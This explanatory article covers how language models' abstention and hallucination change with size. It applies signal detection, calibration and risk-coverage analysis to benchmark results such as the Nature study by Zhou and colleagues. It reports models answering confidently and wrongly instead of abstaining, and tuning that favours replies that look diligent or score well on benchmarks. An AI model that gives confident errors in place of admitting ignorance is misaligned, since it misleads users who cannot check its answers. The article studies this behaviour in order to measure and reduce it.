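# How the threshold between answering and abstaining shifts with model size

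## Answering, abstaining and how the choice is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from a very large body of existing writing. Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and the larger ones hold more facts but cost more to run. When a user asks a factual question, the model may answer or abstain, which means replying that it does not know.

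Larger models know more, but it is less clear how their abstentions change. A large model may abstain less often than a small one because it knows more of the answers, because it is better or worse at judging what it knows, or because it answers on weaker evidence. A raw count of abstentions doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone relying on the answers.

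*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, illustrates its grading with a question that asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A model might give the right answer, 24.8, give a wrong one, such as 28.0, or abstain by saying that it isn't certain of the value without checking a table. Suppose gpt-oss-20b abstains and gpt-oss-120b, the larger model that OpenAI released with it in August 2025, answers. The large model then has one fewer abstention than the small one, whether it knows the value and replies 24.8 or makes a confident error and replies 28.0.

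Most published numbers sort replies into right, wrong and "I don't know", which is a simplification. Jackson and colleagues grade a reply of "25" as partly right. Their grading instructions count refusals and empty replies as "not attempted", along with a reply in which the model says it doesn't know and then names two candidates, one of them correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls the three-way split a false trichotomy, since a model can also hedge, leave out a detail or ask a question back.

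They do not all come with the same denominator, though. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + abstained)

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the same name for the share of all questions answered incorrectly. Computing both measures shows that the difference matters. The card has results on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, and on PersonQA, which asks for facts about people. In the table below, abstentions are the questions answered neither correctly nor incorrectly.

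| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, 20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63.0% |
| PersonQA, 120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 69.9% |
| SimpleQA, 20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| SimpleQA, 120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94.0% |

On PersonQA, the larger model hallucinates less by OpenAI's definition but more by the definition in *AA-Omniscience*, even though both are applied to the same replies. On SimpleQA, it hallucinates less by both definitions and abstains more often than the small model. Whether the larger model appears to hallucinate more or less therefore depends on the test and on the denominator used to calculate the rate.

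### What size means, and what changes along with it

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The effect of size is easiest to see within a single family of models, which share a developer, architecture and training recipe and differ in little but parameter count. The gpt-oss pair comes close to this, but "size" is still ambiguous because both models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each piece of text. By OpenAI's count, the large model has 116.8 billion parameters and the small one has 20.9 billion, a ratio of 5.6. At each step, the large model uses 5.1 billion parameters and the small one uses 3.6 billion, a ratio of 1.4. It isn't obvious which ratio should matter for abstention.

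Most comparisons are messier, because developers release new generations every few months and a new generation can behave differently at the same size. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether using a particular tool would be wise in a given situation. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, erred in opposite directions. The earlier one answered yes too rarely and the later one too often. Anyone who compared a small model from one generation with a large model from the next could easily mistake a change like this for an effect of size.

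Comparisons between model sizes should also hold instruction tuning fixed. This is the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with and without it. The two versions separated their right and wrong answers about equally well, but the tuned version assigned high probability to its answers more readily.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and training them to do so can change how often they abstain, even when model size stays the same. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B Instruct abstained in an average of 66% of the cases where it should have. A Llama of the same size, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, did so in 46%, with slightly higher accuracy on answerable questions (81% against 78%). Users can also turn reasoning up or down after training.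 Both gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings, and Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5 at high and minimal effort as separate entries.

Parameter counts are not available for many commercial models, so Jackson and colleagues could plot their results against size only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For the rest, the developer's product tier (small, medium or large) has to stand in for size. Tiers rank a developer's models but don't show how much larger one is than another. Comparing tiers can also mean comparing different generations. In the same results, Anthropic's small model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, got 16% of the questions right and its large model, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 36%, but their version numbers show that they come from different releases.

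### Evidence and a cut-off

Psychologists faced the same problem decades ago when studying people. If one listener reports hearing a faint tone in noise more often than another, she may have sharper hearing, or she may just be more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory separates the two, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the calculations.

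On every trial the listener has some evidence, such as how loud the sound seemed. Trials with a tone produce more evidence on average than trials without one, but both kinds vary, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The listener says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Saying yes when there was a tone is a hit, and saying yes when there was none is a false alarm. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the no-tone trials have a mean of 0, the tone trials have a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0.5. The hit rate H is then 0.9332 and the false-alarm rate FA is 0.3085.

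To get back from these two rates to the picture behind them, one uses z, the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity and criterion are

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Here z(H) is 1.5 and z(FA) is −0.5, so d', the distance between the two means, is 2.0, and c is −0.5. The criterion, c, measures how far the cut-off lies from the neutral point where the two curves cross. It is negative when there is a readiness to say yes and positive when there is a reluctance. Moving the cut-off raises or lowers hits and false alarms together. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves overlap less. In an early practical use of this distinction between overlap and cut-off, researchers found that radiologists who had disagreed for years about the same X-rays did so partly because they used different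 cut-offs.

For a language model, the response is answering. The "signal" questions are those the model would get right if it had to answer, and the "noise" questions are those it would get wrong. When the model can abstain, H is the share of signal questions it answers, and FA is the share of noise questions it answers. Measuring them takes two runs, one where the model must answer and one where it can abstain, and many published evaluations include only the second.

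Now take an invented pair. Each model, if forced to answer 1,000 questions, would get 400 right. (A real large model would get more right than a real small one; holding the number equal isolates the cut-off.)

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.5987 | 0.8944 |
| False-alarm rate FA | 0.1056 | 0.4013 |
| z(H), z(FA) | 0.25, −1.25 | 1.25, −0.25 |
| d' | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | +0.5 | −0.5 |
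| Right | 239 | 358 |
| Wrong | 63 | 241 |
| Abstained | 698 | 401 |

The two models differ only in c. They have the same knowledge and the same ability to distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. The difference in c makes the large model look more knowledgeable, with 358 right answers compared with the small model's 239, but less honest, with a hallucination rate of 38% compared with 8%.

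Real models can come close to this pattern. Dong and colleagues, who use the same formulas with acting as the response, give the example of gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, which had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when a model should call a software tool. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

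In a similar case from question answering, *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of its test subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. The benchmark treats the equal scores as equal breadth of knowledge, but Llama abstained on roughly 31% of the subjects and Gemma on under 3%. If Llama had been forced to answer, it would presumably have got some of that 31% right, which would mean it knows more than Gemma. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of knowledge when models are allowed to abstain.

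### Calibration and discrimination

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe a single cut-off. Researchers can examine every possible cut-off at once if the model reports a confidence for each answer, or if they can read one from its output probabilities.

Confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are right, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Confidence discriminates when right answers tend to receive higher values than wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports 30% confidence on every item. If about 30% of its answers are right, its calibration error is close to zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers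 from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always yields zero calibration error. Such confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain, since any threshold makes the model answer everything or nothing.

A model can also be badly calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. For example, if a model gets half its questions wrong but assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, a threshold between the two values would remove every error.

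The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from one extreme to the other. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model's two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and its two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The two invented models above, each with a d' of 1.5, would both have an AUROC of about 0.86. AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, not on their scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*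 (2026) prefers it for that reason, since the confidence that models state in words is often badly scaled but may still rank answers well.

AUROC has another advantage over d', which assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that this assumption generally fails when the task is to judge whether one's own answers are correct. Cacioli found that it also failed in language models. In all 42 conditions of his experiment, the evidence for right answers was spread more widely than the evidence for wrong ones. He therefore fitted a version of d' that allows for unequal spread, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored higher than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 1.97 to 1.39. Llama had the lower calibration error, and Cacioli concludes that calibration had hidden Mistral's better discrimination. But Llama has the higher AUROC in his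 results, at 0.773 to 0.713, and he cautions that Mistral's fitted d' depends heavily on how the data are binned. A comparison of d' between two models is therefore somewhat doubtful unless AUROC ranks them in the same order.

AUROC also has a limitation. Fleming and Lau point out that it depends on how well the subject performs the underlying task. Someone who guesses at random on a two-choice test will be right about half the time, but even with perfect self-knowledge they couldn't tell which guesses were right. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because their accuracy nearly always differs. A larger model may have a higher AUROC because a smaller share of its right answers are lucky guesses, even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

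### Choosing the threshold

Given a confidence for each answer, a model or its operator can set a threshold t above which the model answers and below which it abstains. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the invented pair, the small model has 30% coverage and 21% selective risk, while the large model has 60% coverage and 40% selective risk. Researchers often draw the whole risk-coverage curve because neither number is much use without the other. A model can always look safer by answering fewer questions. On the main score in *AA-Omniscience*, which awards a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer, a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth out of 36.

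Where should the threshold go? The classic result is Chow's rule, from 1970: abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. For question answering one can derive it in a few lines. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, so when p(1 + k) > k, or

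p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0, as in ordinary exams and most benchmarks, a blank scores the same as an error. A guess can only help, so the threshold is 0 and the model should always answer. With k = 1 the threshold is 0.5. With k = 3 it is 0.75, so the model should abstain even on some questions where it is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues start with a desired threshold t and calculate the penalty from it, k = t/(1 − t). They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Older work on classifiers instead sets the penalty for abstaining relative to the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where abstaining is penalized 0.2 times as much as an error, so the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8, which corresponds to k = 4.

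Which of the two invented models scores higher depends on the penalty. At k = 0 the large model scores 358 points and the small one 239. At k = 1 the small model leads by 176 to 117, and at k = 3 it still scores 50 while the large one falls to −365. The penalty that each model's behaviour would suit can also be calculated. At the small model's cut-off, the "right" curve is 2.12 times as high as the "wrong" curve. Multiplying this by the model's overall odds of being right, 400 to 600, gives odds of 1.41 to 1, or a probability of 0.59. The small model therefore answers as if k were 1.41. The same calculation for the large model gives a probability of 0.24 and a k of 0.31. The conversion between c and t depends on the share of questions the model could get right, so c and t need not move together once a larger model knows more.

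The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. If a model reports 0.8 when its real chance of being correct is 0.5, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 when it should abstain. Calibration matters less when the operator fixes coverage in advance, for example by accepting only the most reliable 60% of answers. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best policy is to rank cases by expected loss and abstain on those above some cutoff, whether one minimises total cost, maximises coverage under a cap on risk, or minimises risk at a given coverage. A correct ranking is therefore enough when coverage is fixed, but with a fixed penalty one also has to know where in the ranking the probability of being correct crosses k/(1 + k).

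A model also needs the value of k to set its threshold, but evaluators seldom state it. The instructions in *AA-Omniscience* state that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly, but not that each error deducts exactly one point, which would put the best threshold at 0.5. A model could follow those instructions with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.9. Kalai and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the threshold in every question, because otherwise there is no single correct threshold.

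## The view that larger models replace abstentions with errors

This view became prominent in September 2024, when *Nature* published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. They tested 32 language models and reported that the early ones often avoided questions, while the larger and more heavily trained ones much more often gave answers that looked sensible but were wrong. Press coverage presented this as a loss of candour. In the Euronews article *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, Desmarais (2024) wrote that earlier models would say they couldn't find an answer or needed more information, whereas newer ones were more likely to guess.

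When a model gives no answer, its user knows at once that it has failed, but a wrong answer can pass for a right one. If larger models give wrong answers where smaller ones gave none, users may end up worse off even though the larger models get more questions right. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody relied on them for addition. Later models can add numbers of 50 digits or more, which tempts people to use them as calculators, but one of them fails at "Add 3913 and 92". A model that can't do a 100-digit sum would do less harm by abstaining.

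### The models and the questions

The study covers ten of OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-3 ada (2020) to two builds of GPT-4 (2023), ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience. Zhou and colleagues call each group a family, although many models within a family differ in more than size. Seventeen of the 32 are raw text predictors. The other fifteen had further training, such as instruction tuning or training on human feedback, and some of the GPT models also had a filter on their output. They call this further training and filtering "shaping up", and use "scaling up" for adding parameters, data and computation.

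The questions came from five domains:

- 3,142 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits
- 1,570 anagrams of words with 3 to 20 letters
- 2,341 questions that ask for the largest city within a given distance of another city
- about 1,500 multiple-choice science questions, a third of them at graduate level
- 730 transformations of information, such as extracting the domain from an email address or rescheduling an agenda

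The researchers asked every model each question in 15 natural wordings. They set output randomness to zero and used no system prompt, the standing instructions where an operator could tell a model when to abstain. This produced about 4.2 million replies, too many to grade by hand, so they wrote pattern-matching rules to sort them as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

They also estimated how hard each question looks to a person. For most domains they picked a measurable feature that tracks difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram or the obscurity of a city. They then used a human study to convert these features to a scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of ordinary people who would fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35 on this scale, unscrambling "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and a 16-letter anagram scores 97.

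### Fewer avoided questions, more wrong answers

In the GPT series, avoidance falls steeply between GPT-3 ada and text-davinci-003, a tuned model from 2022, and wrong answers increasingly replace it. Avoidance rises slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappears with GPT-4. The LLaMA models show a milder but still clear change between the first and the last, and the authors report that their observations also hold for BLOOM. Accuracy also rises in all three groups. "They are answering almost everything these days", the project's leader, José Hernández-Orallo, told *Nature*'s reporters. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* repeats the quote.

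To look at failures separately from successes, Zhou and colleagues use the same ratio as the hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience*, but without the category for partly right answers. They call a tendency towards high values "ultracrepidarian", an old word for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. The ratio increased substantially with the amount of computation used to train the models.

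The ratio can rise without any increase in the number of errors, however, as it did for the gpt-oss pair on PersonQA. Among the tuned models in the study, correct answers increased with scale and wrong answers did not decrease. Among the raw models, wrong answers increased considerably as well, so the raw models fit the claim of replacement best. (Counts like these can't show whether any model lowered its threshold.)

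Some of the extra accuracy on the science questions comes from chance. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that guesses at 100 questions it would otherwise have avoided gains about 25 right answers and 75 wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues mark the share expected from chance on their charts so that readers can discount it.

Zhou and colleagues found little evidence that models avoid the hardest questions, which could make them reliable even if they rarely avoided questions overall. As difficulty rose, accuracy fell, but avoidance seldom rose fast enough to keep errors from becoming more frequent. People, by contrast, tend to hold back on problems beyond their ability, as Lexin Zhou points out in the Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024). Users could not escape errors by asking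 only easy questions, since the models got some of those wrong too. Even at the lowest level of difficulty, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, excluding chance successes on the science questions.

This result also makes the lost avoidance look less valuable. If a model avoids easy questions about as often as hard ones, its avoidance gives the user little warning of when it is likely to be wrong. The researchers did find a few weak correlations between avoidance and difficulty, several of them in the newest models. On anagrams, cities and science, GPT-3.5-turbo and both builds of GPT-4 avoided harder questions somewhat more often. GPT-4 seldom avoided anything, but in those domains its avoidance was more closely correlated with difficulty than that of most older models.

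Wrong answers matter more because users often miss them. In a second human study, participants read models' replies and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as right, according to Engadget. They did well only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is straightforward. On other questions, they often accepted wrong answers even when they could recognise that the question was hard and could have said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues concede that most of the participants, recruited online, were not experts. A chemist might do better at checking an answer about chemistry, but the study is a fair model of the many people who ask chatbots about subjects they don't know well.

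### How much of the change comes from size

Much of the contrast between the oldest and newest models reflects other changes as well as size. This problem is worst in the GPT series, because OpenAI changed the tuning repeatedly and did not disclose the size of GPT-4 or the training data for any of its tuned models. The table below separates the comparisons, using the parameter counts, training data and tuning that Zhou and colleagues list.

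| Models compared | Parameters | What else differs | Size alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada, babbage, curie, davinci | 350 million to 175 billion | Nothing listed | Yes |
| GPT-3 davinci and text-davinci-001 to 003 | 175 billion each | Tuning, perhaps data | No, size is constant |
| text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 | Undisclosed for GPT-4 | Tuning, filtering, perhaps data | No |
| LLaMA 7b and 13b | 7 and 13 billion | Nothing listed | Yes |
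| LLaMA 33b and 65b | 33 and 65 billion | Nothing listed | Yes |
| LLaMA-2 7b, 13b, 70b (raw) | 7 to 70 billion | Nothing listed | Yes |
| LLaMA-2-chat 7b, 13b, 70b (tuned) | 7 to 70 billion | Nothing listed | Yes |
| BLOOM, six sizes (raw) | 560 million to 176 billion | About 5% more text for the largest | Nearly |
| BLOOMz, six sizes (tuned) | 560 million to 176 billion | Up to 5% more text; lower numerical precision for the largest | Nearly |

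Nine of the models, six from BLOOM and three from LLaMA-2, come in both a raw and a tuned version with the same size and initial training, so any difference within a pair must come from tuning. Zhou and colleagues combined these pairs with the other models whose training computation they knew, and found that the tuned models avoided far fewer questions than the raw ones and gave far more wrong answers. Tuning can therefore replace abstentions with errors without any increase in size.

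The GPT series supports the same conclusion. GPT-3 davinci and its three tuned successors all have 175 billion parameters, so parameter count cannot explain any fall in avoidance between davinci and the last of the three. GPT-3.5-turbo, which the authors believe is the same size, avoided answering slightly more often than the model before it.

Size does seem to have an effect of its own, since the share of wrong answers also rose considerably with scale among the raw, untuned models. However, the authors measure scale by training computation, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. LLaMA-7b and LLaMA-2-7b have the same number of parameters, but the second took about twice as much computation because it trained on twice as much text. Some of the trend attributed to scale may therefore come from the additional training text.

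The evidence on scale for tuned models, which are closest to the assistants people use, comes from only nine models: six BLOOMz and three LLaMA-2-chat. BLOOMz had instruction training on many tasks but no alignment training, while LLaMA-2-chat was trained on human feedback and had several kinds of safety training. In both groups the largest model gave the most correct answers but was no better than other tuned models at keeping its replies free of errors. This is about as much as the study can support for tuned models, and it doesn't show that they make more errors as they grow.

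Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models may replace abstentions with errors because developers were aiming for high benchmark scores and replies that look diligent. They note that tuning has usually penalised hedging, and they do not argue that growth in model size must have this effect. They would like developers to look for the right level of avoidance instead of trying to eliminate it.

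### Avoidance that isn't abstention

The study's avoidant category is wider than abstention. It includes refusals, hedges and explanations of why the model won't answer, but also text that doesn't address the question, which the authors call non-conforming. A raw model continues whatever text it receives. In an invented example, a model given "Add 3913 and 92" might write another exercise. This shows that the model didn't treat the text as a question, but it doesn't show whether the model could tell that the sum was too hard for it.

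Zhou and colleagues report that the raw models' avoidance tended to be of this kind. A larger raw model may therefore avoid fewer questions simply because it is better at recognising what the prompt asks for. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) gives some support to this reading. It compared models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data with the same procedure, on questions that ask for lists of facts. The larger models recalled more correct answers and misunderstood the task format less often.

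The same paper also tested models on questions about invented entities, which have no correct answers. Models with fewer than one billion parameters fabricated about 15% of their answers, and larger ones more than 30%. This supports the claim that larger models make more errors, because no gain in knowledge could have produced a right answer to these questions. But models of every size failed to abstain. The smaller models often produced repetitive text, which became less common as size increased, so the additional fabrications replaced repetitive text rather than abstentions.

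Tuning changed the kind of avoidance as well as the amount. Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models produced less non-conforming text and more replies along the lines of "I don't know" or "I can't tell". They welcome this change but note that it was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall fall in avoidance. This means that a tuned model may abstain more often than its raw version while avoiding fewer questions in total. It also means that the admissions of ignorance that Desmarais attributes to the early models were more typical of the tuned ones.

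### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from several outside researchers when the study appeared. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the study rigorous, and his colleague Andreas Kaltenbrunner called it very well done. The researchers' main complaint was its age. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out that *Nature* had received the article in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He thought the conclusions probably extended to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which use much the same approach as earlier models, but not necessarily to OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it replies. Curto was more forgiving, because new models appear so often that a study like this has to settle on a list at some point.

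Kaltenbrunner also objected to the tasks because he considers anagrams, additions and geography particularly hard for language models and doubts that many people use chatbots for them. A separate problem for studying abstention is that addition, anagrams and many of the transformations test skill more than factual knowledge. Results from them may not apply to whether a model answers or abstains when asked for somebody's date of birth. The city and science questions are closer to that case.

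Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples from newer models in an online document, covering o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". To test avoidance, they drew tasks at random from the hardest 1% in each domain and showed cases where the models gave wrong answers with no indication that the task was too hard. The o1 models usually spent 50 to 140 seconds or more on such tasks before getting them wrong.

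The authors call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the newer models sometimes answer when they should abstain, but they don't show how often this happens or whether larger models do so more often than smaller ones. The Universitat Politècnica de València nevertheless presented them as a finding that the lack of proper abstention remains a problem in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Haya's check was just as informal. He tried o1-preview on example prompts from the paper and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. The two checks are compatible, because a model can solve more problems than its predecessor and still give wrong answers to the ones it can't solve.

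More recent comparisons within model families are better suited to the question, but their results are mixed. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist, so abstaining was the right response and knowing more facts couldn't supply a correct answer. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters. But Qwen 3-32B and Llama 3-70B hallucinated substantially more than the mid-sized models in their families, and in some cases more than even the smallest. These results therefore support the view only at the top of the size range. OpenAI's gpt-oss pair fits the view less well, since the larger model gave fewer wrong answers on both factual tests in the pair's model card.

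Operators can change how often a model abstains. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models for medicine and other critical areas could have a built-in option to decline, or a separate AI supervisor that tells them when to. Moros-Daval, who co-wrote their study, followed this up in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025) by applying a range of confidence thresholds to a LLaMA model on an arithmetic task. She also wants to account for how hard a question looks to people, so that they can count on either a correct answer or an abstention when they ask something easy. She treats measuring the model's confidence as the first step.

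## The view that larger models know better what they know

If a larger model knows more of the answers and can tell which ones it knows, it should abstain less often. Suppose a user wants an answer only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. A small model might meet that same threshold on a fifth of the questions and a large one on half. On this view, larger models are mostly right to abstain less. A stronger version adds that larger models also judge their own knowledge better, so they make fewer mistakes about which questions to skip.

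The stronger version needs evidence about confidence as well as accuracy. Either calibration or discrimination should improve with size, and preferably both.

### The probability of being right and the probability of knowing

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all were raw text predictors with the same training setup, so the comparison is cleaner than most of those in the *Nature* study.

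The researchers first tested models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model puts on each letter as its confidence. On BIG Bench, a large collection of tasks, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. This result is discouraging for abstention, because choosing "none of the above" is about as close as a multiple-choice test comes to declining to answer.

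In the first of two methods the researchers used for open questions, the model writes an answer, then sees the question again with that answer and judges whether it is true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is called P(True). This needs no extra training, but without examples in the prompt P(True) tends to be near 50% and is poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it becomes reasonably well calibrated. Self-evaluation improved with size on almost all the tasks, which included trivia, arithmetic and programming. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 50% raised accuracy, and larger models gained more, even though their own answers are harder to judge. Models of every size found it easier to sort a small model's answers into right and wrong, because a large model's mistakes are more plausible.

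The second method estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know", before the model proposes an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a training set. They trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label. After training on trivia alone, the larger models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, and the smallest were less so.

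The method transferred only partly to other tasks. These are the AUROC values for the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On unfamiliar tasks, larger models' confidence scores were generally better at separating questions the models could answer from those they could not, but even the largest model's scores were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. It gave low scores to nearly every story-completion item, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have made it abstain from stories it could complete.

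P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general rather than what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) reflects at least some self-knowledge.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers on SimpleQA

OpenAI's researchers found the same trend in commercial models. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and used it to measure calibration in two ways. First they asked each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. Then they asked each question 100 times, with some randomness in the output, and counted how often the most common answer appeared.

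GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini, whether confidence was measured by the percentage a model stated or by how often it repeated an answer. All four models stated percentages higher than their actual accuracy. Repetition matched accuracy more closely, at least for o1-preview, whose most common answers were right about as often as they recurred. The results are curves without error figures, so it's hard to say how large the improvement was. The questions may also exaggerate overconfidence, because the writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies, mostly from GPT-4 models, was wrong.

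Better calibration does not always show up in what a model declines to answer. The o1 pair fits the view, since abstentions fell from 28.5% of questions for o1-mini to 9.2% for o1-preview, while wrong answers also fell, from 63.4% to 48.1%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both abstained on about 1% of questions, so any gain in GPT-4o's self-assessment did not show in its abstention rate. Among Anthropic's Claude 3 models, abstentions fell from 75.3% for the small Haiku to 39.6% for the large Opus. Right answers rose by 18.4 points and wrong answers by 17.3, so on these figures only about half of the lost abstentions became correct answers.

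### Measurements within open families

Open-weight families allow comparisons across more sizes. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a Chinese-language counterpart to OpenAI's test, measured the calibration of four Qwen2.5 models' stated confidence. Calibration improved with each increase in size, from 3 billion parameters to 72 billion, though all four models were overconfident.

Two later studies measure both calibration and discrimination. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that ranges from law to physics. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. In the table, "agreement"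 means the share of ten further replies that don't contradict the model's answer. All other rows use the models' stated confidence.

| Family and test | Sizes (billions) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.66, 0.50, 0.37, 0.32, 0.27, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.58, 0.69, 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 |
| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro, agreement | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, 0.23, 0.18, 0.08 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.74, 0.73, 0.77, 0.82 |
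| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.78, 0.53, 0.35, 0.23 | 0.51, 0.62, 0.68, 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Pro | 8, 70, 405 | 0.36, 0.28, 0.17 | 0.60, 0.64, 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5, ARC | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 | 0.50, 0.21, 0.23, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 | 0.63, 0.41, 0.39, 0.21, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, ARC | 1, 3, 8 | 0.55, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.54 |
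| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, TruthfulQA | 1, 3, 8 | 0.54, 0.43, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.52 |
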